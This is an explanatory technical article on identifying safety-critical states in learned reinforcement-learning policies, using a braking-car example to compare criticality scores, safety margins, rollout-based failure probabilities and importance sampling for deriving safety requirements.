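# Identifying safety-critical states in reinforcement learning policies to elicit safety requirements

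## What is a safety-critical state, and why look for one in a trained policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a drone, a robot arm or a car. The program receives a numerical score for its actions and, over many attempts, shifts towards those that earn the highest total. Training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps each situation to an action, but no written account of the situations in which the policy is dangerous.

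A safety-critical state is one where being in it, or acting wrongly in it, strongly affects the chance of harm. Engineers can look for these states in the design of a conventional controller, because someone wrote the braking rule and chose the distance at which it applies. But if the controller is a learned policy, they have to find the states after training by studying how the policy behaves. They need to identify these states because a safety requirement, which is a testable statement of what the controller or the system around it must do or avoid to prevent harm, usually has to refer to particular situations.

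### States, actions and rewards

Such a problem is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (descriptions of the current situation), the actions available in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state after a given action. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a robot that works from a single camera image cannot tell how fast it is moving, so the same action can lead to different results from two identical images. The image alone therefore doesn't contain enough information to serve as a state.

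A small example is enough for most of what follows. A car approaches an obstacle. Its state is Far, Near or Close, depending on its distance from the obstacle, until the run ends with the car either Stopped or Crashed. In each of the first three states, the car can brake or keep its speed.

| State | If the car brakes | If the car keeps speed | What the learned policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Stopped | Near | keeps speed |
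| Near | Stopped (0.9) or Close (0.1) | Close | brakes |
| Close | Stopped (0.5) or Crashed (0.5) | Crashed | keeps speed |

The policy makes a mistake in Close. Training can easily fail to correct such a mistake, because a car that brakes in Near seldom reaches Close and so has few chances to learn what to do there.

Training also needs a reward, a number that the agent (the learning program) receives after each step. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The return is written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Bista illustrates the difference between reward and return with a drone that serves as a flying base station and is low on battery. Hovering over a crowd of users earns the most reward now, but flying off to recharge can earn a larger return. The Q-value of an action, written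 Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Many algorithms learn to estimate Q-values and pick the action with the highest estimate.

### Why a reward is not a safety requirement

*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts an established hazard analysis method to learned controllers, notes that the reward function implicitly defines all objectives, including safety. Safety becomes one term in a sum, and other terms can outweigh it. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that drives fast, breaking traffic rules and endangering pedestrians, because it has correctly learned that arriving earlier earns more reward.

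Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how published reward functions handle this trade-off. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both scores, seven gave the crash the higher score.

The other two failed a finer test. Suppose a parked car scores 0, a completed trip 100 and a crash −900. A policy that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth averages 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, the same as staying parked, so any policy slightly better than that counts as worth deploying. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for each reward function and converted it into kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often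 as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score at least as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards, and all of them are research code from 2021 or earlier, so the figures are no guide to cars on sale today. The same calculation applies to any reward that adds up progress and collisions.

Raising the penalty for a collision may teach a policy never to move, because it crashes often early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true reward to match the risk tolerance people want and softening it only temporarily, while the policy is still learning. That seems right, but it implies that the penalty that makes learning work differs from the one that expresses acceptable risk. Designers have little guidance for setting the penalty that expresses acceptable risk. *A Review of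 Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the automotive standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF and finds in neither an explicit definition of safety that a designer could build into a reward.

In the procedure from *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), engineers first set safety requirements for the whole system, then translate them for the learned component. At that point they can see which requirements will be hard to encode in a reward.

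*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) treats the constrained Markov decision process as the standard model for safe reinforcement learning. This cleaner arrangement keeps harm out of the reward and counts it as a separate cost. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays below a set bound. This bound looks much more like a requirement, but in its basic form it limits an average over whole runs from the usual starting points. A policy can stay within it and still do the wrong thing every time it reaches a rare state, as the braking car does.

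### Why the danger is hard to read off a neural network

The braking car's policy fits in a table, and anyone who reads the table can find the mistake in Close. Policies for real tasks are mostly neural networks, which turn sensor readings into actions through long chains of arithmetic on learned numbers. No line in the network corresponds to "brake below five metres". The agent discovers the relevant features of a state without manual engineering, as *RL-STPA* notes, so the developers have no list of the quantities on which the decision depends. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such policies "notoriously difficult to interpret".

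Q-values, where the algorithm produces them, are of limited help because they are in units of reward, so a low value can mean a likely collision or merely a long detour. Mathematical proof is possible in principle, but Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that verifying the safety of such a policy is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves every large case of such problems quickly. They add that testing before deployment cannot guarantee to uncover every corner case. The remaining option is to study the policy's behaviour, meaning what it does in a given state and what tends to follow.

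### Unsafe states and the states before them

An unsafe state is one in which the harm has already happened. Zolfagharian and colleagues define it as a state, such as a collision, that violates at least one safety requirement, and add that the run often ends there. In the example, only Crashed is unsafe. Finding it is of little use to an engineer, who already knows that the system must not crash. The useful states come earlier, when the policy's actions can still affect the outcome.

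Rieder and colleagues give a small example in which a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it will reach position 5 in the next step without a collision, but it will then hit the object within two more steps even if it brakes. The decision that matters is therefore made at position 3, before the collision at position 7.

To find such states one can work backwards from the harm. Fixing the policy removes all choice from the Markov decision process and leaves only chance, so every state acquires a definite failure probability, the chance of reaching an unsafe state from there under that policy. For the braking car the calculation takes three lines:

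- Close: the policy keeps speed and crashes for certain, so the failure probability is 1.
- Near: the policy brakes, and with probability 0.1 the car slides on into Close, which gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- Far: the policy keeps speed and always arrives in Near, so the failure probability is again 0.1.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, look only one step ahead. They call a state safety-critical if at least one action there has a nonzero probability of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. This definition is attractive because an engineer can often supply that information without a full model of the environment. In the braking-car example, Close is safety-critical but Near is not, because no action in Near can cause a crash in the next step. Yet keeping speed in Near always leads to Close, while braking leads there only one time in ten. The definition also requires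 a safe policy to choose, in every safety-critical state, an action that cannot lead to harm in the next step. Close has no such action, so even the best policy for the car counts as unsafe.

### Danger from the environment and danger from the policy

A state can have a high failure probability either because no policy could have done better from there or because this policy did not take a better action that was available. Telling these cases apart requires a second number for each state, the failure probability if the safest possible policy took over there. Rieder and colleagues call this the risk of the state, but "minimal risk" is less ambiguous. In Close, the safest action is to brake, which leaves a minimal risk of 0.5. In Near, it is to brake and, if that fails, to brake again, which leaves 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In Far, braking is certain to stop the car, so the minimal risk is 0.

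| State | Failure probability under the learned policy | Minimal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.1 | 0 |
| Near | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Close | 1 | 0.5 |

Half of the danger in Close comes from the environment and half from the policy. In Near, the policy takes the right action, but its failure probability is still twice what it needs to be because the policy makes a mistake one step later. Someone who checked only the action in Near would therefore find nothing to correct.

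In Far the whole 0.1 is avoidable, but keeping speed there is not necessarily wrong, because a car that brakes whenever there is something in the distance will not get anywhere. Under one of the definitions of safety that Gu and colleagues collect, an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state, so no policy is safe once the car is in Near. Most practical work accepts some risk and sets a threshold. Rieder and colleagues use such a threshold to sort states into four classes of risk.

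Control theory makes the same split more sharply. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) considers deterministic systems, where a state either still allows the controller to avoid failure forever or does not. The states that do allow it form the viability kernel. Some actions within the kernel are fatal, but for a given controller the only ones that matter are those closer to its preferred action than the nearest survivable action is. The paper calls these the critical set. It tests the idea on a toy hovercraft with a simple fixed controller, using an algorithm that learns which actions to forbid. After 196 samples and four failures, the algorithm had recovered only 57% of the survivable state-action pairs, yet the corrected controller differed from the best safe one by an average of just 2% of the action range. When a random controller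 replaced the fixed one, every fatal action within the kernel became relevant, and the algorithm had to map nearly the whole space. Looking for the dangers of one policy can therefore take much less exploration than looking for all dangers, but the findings may not carry over when the policy changes.

Nobody can calculate minimal risk by hand in a realistic simulator, so testers use substitutes. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) collected the failures of a conventional, non-learned driving planner in simulated traffic and checked whether either of two modifications to its behaviour would have prevented them. If neither did, the failure was counted as unavoidable. In a crossing scene, 11 of 23 failures were unavoidable with fairly uniform traffic, and 80 of 235 with more varied traffic. These counts are best read as upper limits,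 since a better planner might have avoided some of those failures.

Another substitute needs no second controller. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool of the same name, describes a test of a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. The developers found starting positions that the policy could handle, then made them easier by setting the pole more upright. The policy failed in over 100 of these easier cases. Since the harder start was manageable, the easier one presumably was too, so the fault lies with the policy. This method takes almost no effort to apply, but it relies on the tester judging correctly which starts are easier.

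The distinction also matters legally. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations vehicle standards forum has adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The draft, which the law firm Sidley summarised in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), rules out driving behaviour that causes a collision. Where a collision "cannot be avoided", the system should aim to make it less severe. The draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, so manufacturers have to find their own way to show whether the system caused a given crash or could not have avoided it.

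### What an engineer wants from the analysis

The engineer wants to know which states to examine, how dangerous they are, and what to require. For the braking car, the state to examine is Close, even though the car reaches it in only one in ten runs from Far. From Close, the policy crashes with probability 1, and even the best possible policy would crash with probability 0.5. The first requirement is therefore that the car must brake in Close. Braking still leaves an even chance of a crash, so a second requirement must keep the car out of Close. How strict to make the second requirement depends on how much risk people will accept in order to get somewhere.

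## How can one tell which decisions of a policy matter most?

For the braking car, a few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the state that needs attention. But a neural network in a simulator may make thousands of decisions in one run, and most do not affect how the run ends. Researchers have therefore looked for a score that a program can compute at every step, so that engineers need to study only the highest-scoring steps. These scores are meant to measure criticality, which is how much return the policy loses if another action replaces its own in a given state.

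### Gaps between the values of actions

The oldest measures compare the Q-values of the available actions. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) traces them to work by Torrey and Taylor in 2013. In an early use, a trained agent that could give a learner only a limited number of hints saved them for states with a high importance score. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this rule importance advising.

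Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the same idea to time attacks. Their attacker slightly alters what the agent observes, so that the agent takes the action it would otherwise rank last. To escape detection, the attacker should do this as rarely as possible. For a policy that gives each action a probability π(s, a), the score of a state is

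c(s) = maxₐ π(s, a) − minₐ π(s, a)

For agents that produce Q-values instead, Lin and colleagues first convert the values into probabilities. In the video game Pong, where a paddle has to meet a ball, the score is low while the ball is far away and high just before it arrives. Across five Atari games, attacking only the high-scoring steps cut the agents' reward as much as attacking every step, with a quarter as many attacks.

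Other researchers left out the conversion and worked with Q-values directly. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) sets two such formulas side by side. Amir and Amir took the best Q-value minus the worst. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, took the best minus the average:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

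Here |A| is the number of actions. Best-minus-worst measures the loss from taking the worst action, and best-minus-average measures the average loss from acting at random. The two can differ a lot. Huang and colleagues divided the steering in their driving simulator into 200 actions. If one is disastrous and the other 199 are harmless, best-minus-worst is large and best-minus-average is close to zero.

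Huang and colleagues wanted to show people a policy's most important states so they could judge how far to trust it. In their first study, 72 online participants looked at hand-picked sets of Pong states, some with a deliberate error, then chose the situations in which they would take over from the policy. Trust fell sharply when the set showed the policy making a wrong move, but did not fall significantly when an important state was missing.

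A second study, with 60 participants, used two trained driving policies with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 steps and one per 640. The worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one handled. Participants saw both policies either in their ten most important situations, in ten randomly chosen ones, or during a one-minute drive. Only participants who saw the important situations took control significantly more often from the worse policy. They also reported trusting it less, but that difference was not significant. A short list of high-scoring states therefore probably helps a reviewer spot wrong actions in those states, though the Pong result suggests that the reviewer will not notice what the list leaves out.

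Later methods learn importance from whole runs. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a statistical model that predicts a run's final reward and identifies the time steps that most influence the prediction. For a lost game of Pong, the method outputs steps that mattered for the defeat (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). StateMask, which *RICE* (2024) builds on, trains a second network to replace the policy's action with a random one wherever this leaves the final reward unchanged. Steps where the action can be replaced this way count as non-critical (*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

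StateMask measures how much the average result changes when a random action replaces the policy's own, so a replacement in a state that the policy seldom reaches has little effect. If a crash is worth −1, a random action in Near changes the braking car's average result by 0.45. The car reaches Close in only one run in ten, so a random action there changes the average by 0.025.

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) has the same weakness. It ranks a policy's decisions with a technique from software debugging, then keeps only the top-ranked ones and substitutes a default action everywhere else. The pruned policies performed about as well as the originals, so the replaced decisions hardly affect average performance, but that can also be true of a decision that prevents one crash in ten thousand runs.

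### Measuring the loss by simulation

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual test of such scores, which disturbs the policy at high-scoring steps and checks that the reward falls. Because the test never disturbs low-scoring steps, it cannot show whether some of them matter just as much. The scores are also hard to interpret, since an operator cannot tell from a difference between two probabilities how many points a mistake would lose or how many hours of delay it would cause.

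They therefore begin with a quantity that anyone with a suitable simulator can check. True criticality is the expected drop in return when n random actions in a row replace the policy's own:

c(t, n; π) = E[R | π] − E[R | π′(t, n)]

R is the discounted return from step t onwards. The altered policy π′(t, n) picks actions uniformly at random for n steps from step t, then follows π again.

To estimate this, a program runs the policy up to step t, saves the simulator's state, then lets the policy continue and records the return. Next, it reloads the saved state, takes n random actions, hands control back to the policy and records the return again. It repeats this second run with new random actions, averages the returns and subtracts that average from the return of the undisturbed run. Grushin and colleagues used at least ten repeats and continued until the average was within 0.2 of the true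 value with 95% confidence. They counted rewards over 459 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards have less than 1% of their original weight. If the simulator involves chance, the undisturbed run must also be repeated, and the method does not work unless the simulator can save its state.

Grushin and colleagues use random actions rather than the action the policy ranks worst, because the policy's ranking may be wrong and that action may be harmless. However, real mistakes are seldom random, and the harm random actions do depends heavily on the environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives the example of an agent in the building game Minecraft that acts at random and almost certainly changes very little. Random actions can cancel one another out, so several wrong actions in the same direction could still be fatal in a state with low criticality.

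### From a quick proxy to a safety margin

These simulations are too slow to run while a drone is in the air, so Grushin and colleagues pair true criticality with a proxy that takes almost no time to compute. The proxy, a variant of the score from Lin and colleagues, is the highest Q-value minus the lowest or, for agents that produce probabilities, the highest log-probability minus the lowest.

They then measured how the proxy relates to true criticality. For each combination of game and agent, they ran 1,000 episodes (complete games) and picked one step from each. They chose half of these steps at random and the other half to cover the range of proxy values evenly, since high values are rare. At every chosen step, they recorded the proxy and estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. Doing this for two games and two agents took about a week on one desktop computer.

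Suppose the proxy's current value is 3. The program takes the recorded steps with values near 3 and computes the 95th percentile of the loss of return after one random action, after two, after four and so on. The user sets a tolerance ζ, the largest acceptable loss. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this percentile, and that for every smaller number tested, is at most ζ.

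That proviso is necessary because taking more random actions can do less damage than taking fewer. In Near, the braking car loses 0.45 after one random action but only 0.31 after two, because the second may happen to be braking in Close, where the policy does not brake. Grushin and colleagues similarly found that for one Pong agent, 32 random actions often did less damage than 16.

They tested the margins on Pong and on Beamrider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemies. One agent was trained with APE-X and chooses actions by Q-value, while the other was trained with A3C and produces action probabilities. The relation between proxy and true criticality was noisy. In Pong, the A3C agent's proxy seemed to understate the importance of a range of situations, even though the agent won nearly every point. On 200 steps not used to calculate them, the 95% bounds were still correct in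 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions.

Whether a small margin warns of a real failure is a separate matter. Grushin and colleagues checked it only in Beamrider, since the Pong agents hardly ever lost a point. Over 100 episodes they compared the margins shortly before the loss of the ship with the average over all steps:

| Agent | Tolerance ζ | One step before the loss | Four steps before | Average over all steps |
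|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

Margins are clearly smaller just before a loss. Four steps before a loss, the A3C agent's margin is already well below average, but the APE-X agent's margin gives practically no warning.

Grushin and colleagues also looked at the proxy alone. In 47% of the A3C agent's losses and 22% of the APE-X agent's, the proxy value just before the loss was among the highest 5% of values from all episodes. If the proxy were unrelated to losses, both figures would be about 5%, so it clearly carries information. But a supervisor who watched only those steps would have missed 53% of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of the APE-X agent's. There would also be many false alarms, because the top 5% of a 2,000-step episode is about 100 steps for each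 lost ship.

### A state where random actions help

The braking car example shows a more serious problem. Suppose a crash has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. In Near, the policy brakes, which gives an expected return of −0.1. A random action is equally likely to brake or keep speed, and keeping speed leads to Close, where the policy always crashes. The expected return of a random action is therefore 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.55, and the criticality of Near is −0.1 − (−0.55) = 0.45.

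In Close, the policy keeps its speed and always crashes, for a return of −1. A random action brakes half the time, and braking avoids half of the crashes, so the expected return rises to −0.75. The criticality is −1 − (−0.75) = −0.25, which is negative because acting at random is better than following the policy.

| State | Failure probability | Best minus worst | Best minus average | True criticality, one random action |
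|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Near | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Close | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

For a single random action, true criticality compares the average action with the action that the policy takes, whereas the formula from Huang and colleagues compares it with the best action. The two agree in Near, where the policy acts correctly, but have opposite signs in Close. Sorting the states by true criticality would put Close at the bottom of the list. The safety margin is even more misleading, because it is unlimited in Close. Any action there ends the run, so no number of random actions adds more loss than the tolerance. The bound behind the margin is correct, but it limits only the additional loss from random actions and does not cover the crash that the policy is about to cause by itself.

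Grushin and colleagues recognise the difficulty, but reply that in such states true criticality may be low while the proxy usually stays high. A policy takes a fatal action because that action worked well in similar situations during training. If the choice mattered in those situations, the network will have learned a strong preference, which carries over to the state where it is wrong.

This holds when the policy is confident in its mistake. Suppose the braking policy gives "keep speed" a probability of 0.99 in Close. The difference between the logarithms is then about 4.6, which is high. But the car reaches Close so seldom that training may have left the two actions with nearly equal probabilities, say 0.55 for "keep speed" and 0.45 for braking. If the controller always takes the more probable action, it still crashes every time, yet the difference is only 0.2. Accurate Q-values would show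 a gap of 0.5 in Close, as in the table, but an agent that had them and chose the best action would brake. A policy's own estimates are therefore not a reliable warning in states where it errs.

In Beamrider, every lost ship is a case in which following the policy ended badly. The proxy was very high before nearly half of the losses with the A3C agent, but before fewer than a quarter with the APE-X agent, so "usually" seems too strong. The data behind the margins also exclude the last 32 steps of every episode, where one would expect to find states like Close.

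The definition improves if the best possible policy replaces the learned one throughout the formula. The scores then become 0.025 in Far, 0.225 in Near and 0.25 in Close, so the worst state, Close, moves to the top. Grushin and colleagues considered this version but rejected it as impractical, since finding an optimal policy can be intractable. Model checking can rank the states this way when engineers have a complete mathematical model of the environment.

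### Newer measures and what they compare

Measures from 2025 and 2026 differ mostly in which actions they compare. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, compare the action of a human expert with the same action plus a small error. They work with robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and they want to know at which moments precision counts. Their score is

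C(s) = max over δ of Q̄(s, a + δ) − Q̄(s, a)

where a is the expert's action, δ is an error no larger than a fixed limit, and Q̄ is a learned estimate that is higher the more likely the task is to fail. To obtain Q̄, they leave the robot's policy fixed and train an adversary that adds small disturbances to its actions until the task fails.

In a simulated task in which a robot picks up a hammer, the score peaks while the gripper lines up with the handle, just before the grasp. A small misalignment at that moment makes the hammer fall, even though little seems to be happening. The best-minus-average gap and a related measure, the variance of the Q-values over all actions, both miss that phase and peak later. Ciftci and colleagues say this is because the older measures cover all possible actions, including wild ones that no trained robot would take.

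They also used each measure to decide which moments a robot should practise most. Average success over four simulated tasks was 48.5% with no weighting, 46.0% with the best-minus-average gap, 49.2% with the variance and 61.5% with their own score, though the peg insertion task did not benefit. The difference is large, but the comparison is indirect because it tests which score helps training, not which one finds the true critical moments. On a real robot, with 25 trials per task, success rose from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging up a roll of tape.

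Using an expert's action as the reference solves the problem in the state Close. If the expert brakes there and keeping speed counts as an admissible error, the score is 0.5 whatever the policy does. However, this method can only score states that appear in the demonstrations, and a good driver's recordings will contain few states like Close.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the policy's action with others the same policy might have taken. They studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states from 70 tasks, they drew new actions from the agent's own distribution, let the agent finish without further randomness, and computed the standard deviation of the final reward across these runs. The choice of action made almost no difference in more than half of the states, but in about 10% the standard deviation was above 0.4.

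Because this procedure takes a lot of computation, they looked for a proxy and chose entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. States with high criticality had clearly higher entropy. Huang and colleagues had proposed the reverse, that low entropy marks the important states. The two views are compatible because Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can while still doing its task well, so it commits to one action only where the choice matters. A language-model agent, by contrast, has several plausible actions mainly where the decision is hard. Important states can therefore have either high or low entropy, and anyone using entropy to find them has to know how the policy was trained.

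A measure that samples from the policy's own actions also cannot detect a mistake that the policy makes every time. The braking car always keeps its speed in Close, so every sample gives the same action, and the standard deviation is zero. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines a state as routine if every action that the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of returns. Under this definition, a policy that never varies its actions has no critical states. The definition is suitable for finding decisions that a training algorithm can learn from, which is its purpose, but not for a safety review.

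The spread of rewards across actions can also be larger when a random choice loses less, as Grushin and colleagues show with an example of 21 possible actions. If the policy's action earns 100 and the other twenty earn −100 each, a random choice earns about 190 less than the policy's action on average, and the standard deviation is about 43. If the rewards instead run evenly from −100 to 100, a random choice earns only 100 less on average, but the standard deviation rises to about 61.

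Of the recent proposals, *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes the least computation, as it needs no further simulation. It draws several candidate actions from a robot's policy and measures how far apart they lie in the network's internal representation. The researchers report that this disagreement correlates with criticality measured by rollouts, which are simulated runs of the policy from the state in question. They use the disagreement to train a separate program that selects the best candidate, which raised task success by up to 13.6 percentage points over taking a single sample. Like the standard deviation, the disagreement is zero wherever the policy has only one candidate.

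### Costly decisions and dangerous states

Even a perfect measure of criticality can give high scores to states that are not dangerous. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the best-minus-worst gap to a small version of the game Pac-Man and finds large gaps in states where Pac-Man is next to food. Eating the food or turning away makes a large difference to the points, but nobody is at risk. A simple remedy for this part of the problem is to calculate the gap from a return that counts only harm, as in the braking example.

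*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes two cases where the remedy does not help. In one, a car follows another at a proper distance with vehicles on both sides. Holding its speed is safe and almost anything else causes a collision, so the gap is large even though the situation is ordinary. In the other, no action can prevent an imminent collision. All actions are equally bad, so the gap is close to zero even though this is the most dangerous state. True criticality also fails in this second case, because random actions cannot make a certain crash worse.

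Du and Driggs-Campbell propose to learn from human judgement instead. People label simulated traffic situations as dangerous or not. A Bayesian neural network learns to predict these labels from the car's observations, its action and the actions of the vehicles around it. For each state, the network gives a range of predictions. Their mean μ estimates how likely people are to call the state dangerous, and their variance σ² measures how uncertain the prediction is.

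They put this classifier to work in adaptive stress testing, a technique in which a search program controls the surroundings of a system and receives a reward for making it fail. Here the program steered the eight vehicles nearest to a car with a learned driving policy, on a simulated three-lane highway. At each step before a collision, it received the reward

(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h

where h is a simple measure based on the distance to the car in front and β brings the two terms to a similar scale. When the classifier is sure of its prediction, its estimate dominates. When it is unsure, the distance measure takes over.

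In the failing runs that the search produced, Du and Driggs-Campbell counted the steps that violated Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe driving distances. In one of two starting configurations, the median share of such steps was 21% when the search used only the distance measure and 32% when it also used the human labels. A search that used the best-minus-average gap did only slightly better than one that used only the distance measure. The test is fair because the formulas are independent of the labels, but it covers only one driving policy. It shows that the failing runs contained more unsafe driving, but doesn't show whether the search found more failures or more likely ones.

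For the braking car, a human observer would probably call Close dangerous whatever the policy does there. The label does not depend on the policy's estimates, so a mistaken policy cannot distort it. But the label does not show whether the policy acts correctly there, and people can label only the dangers they recognise.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model for a similar task. The model is given a record of a robot's movements and told to identify the critical states, judge the action in each and supply a better one where necessary. This could make labelling much cheaper, but the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. Under one instruction, an action is incorrect if it greatly affects future reward, so braking in Near would need correcting, although it is the right action and the one that matters most. Neither human nor language-model labels give the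 probability of a crash, which an engineer needs to decide how strict a requirement should be.

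## How is the chance of failure from a given state estimated?

For the braking car, each failure probability followed from a table of transition probabilities. Nobody has such a table for a realistic simulator, but if the simulator can save and reload its state, engineers can run the policy from a chosen state as often as they like and count the runs that end in harm.

### Counting failures in rollouts

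Suppose k of N rollouts from a state end in an unsafe state. The estimated failure probability is p̂ = k/N. As long as the rollouts include a fair number of failures and successes, a 95% confidence interval is approximately

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

If the braking car crashes in 40 of 400 rollouts from Near, the estimate is 0.1 and the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.13. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many rollouts.

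The formula breaks down when no rollout fails, because it then gives an interval of zero width around zero. Instead, one can ask how high the failure probability p could be before a clean record becomes implausible. All N rollouts succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for N gives

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.01 the result is 298.1, so 299 rollouts without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 0.01. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million rollouts without a failure. If one of the 299 rollouts fails, the bound rises from 0.01 to about 0.016.

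This confidence applies to each state separately, so an engineer who tests 1,000 states this way should expect up to 50 of the bounds to be wrong. The bounds also apply only to the simulator. If the simulated brakes grip better than the real ones, running more rollouts will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

### Making rare failures common

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show that its car is worth deploying, the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles, or about 300 million for 95% confidence by the formula above. Simulation costs less than test driving but can still require many runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues,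 2026) starts from a walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot, with a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000. Measuring that rate to within a tenth of its value by counting failures would take about 1.1 million rollouts.

Importance sampling makes the rare event common in the tests and then corrects the result. In Near, the braking car slides on into Close with probability 0.1. Suppose testers change the simulator so that it slides half the time. Slides are then five times too common, so each resulting crash counts as only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of a crash. Half the runs contribute 0.2 and the other half contribute nothing, which averages to 0.1, the correct failure probability. The results vary less from run to run, so the same precision takes a ninth as many rollouts. If the true chance of a slide were one in a million, it would take about a millionth as many.

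This is easy here because the testers know that a slide leads to a crash, but in a complex system they have to find out what leads to failure. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to estimate f(x), the chance of failure from start x. Their testers can choose the conditions at the start of a run, such as the shape of a race track, but not the chance events during it. The program draws a start from the usual distribution, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws again. It keeps one in ten starts with an estimated failure probability of 0.01, but only one in a hundred with 0.0001. To correct for this, it weights each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x). If f is accurate, using the square root minimizes the variance of the estimated overall failure probability.

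The network needs examples of failure to learn from, but a good policy rarely fails. A simulated humanoid robot that had trained for 300,000 episodes fell only once in about 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the network on data from earlier stages of training, when the robot fell more often. Using the network, they needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall by the fully trained robot, compared with 110,000 under random testing. In a driving simulator, they needed 5 episodes to find a failure instead of 1,000. The method assumes that a policy late in training fails in ways related to its early failures. Where that is false, the network selects the wrong situations to test.

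This kind of error can also make the estimate unreliable. A start that the network wrongly rates as harmless is rarely sampled, but if it is sampled and the run fails, that one failure gets a very large weight. As a result, most estimates are too low and a few are far too high. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, warn that the variance can be infinite without safeguards, and that even a finite variance does not make the estimate stable for a fixed number of tests.

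A common way to limit the importance weights is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the tests from the ordinary distribution. If the share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture to obtain a high-confidence bound on the failure probability.

Unequal weights still reduce the information that a set of trials provides. He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm picking up a banana and estimated that their method had lowered the failure rate from 11.15% to 3.72%. By the usual measure of effective sample size, the 50 trials provided about as much information as 12 ordinary ones. Even 12 ordinary trials without any failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 22%, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

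### Learning a safety critic

Rollouts estimate the chance of failure for one state at a time, and a robot in operation cannot wait for hundreds of simulated runs before each action. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance of future failure from a state and an action, including states from which no rollout has been started. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used form.

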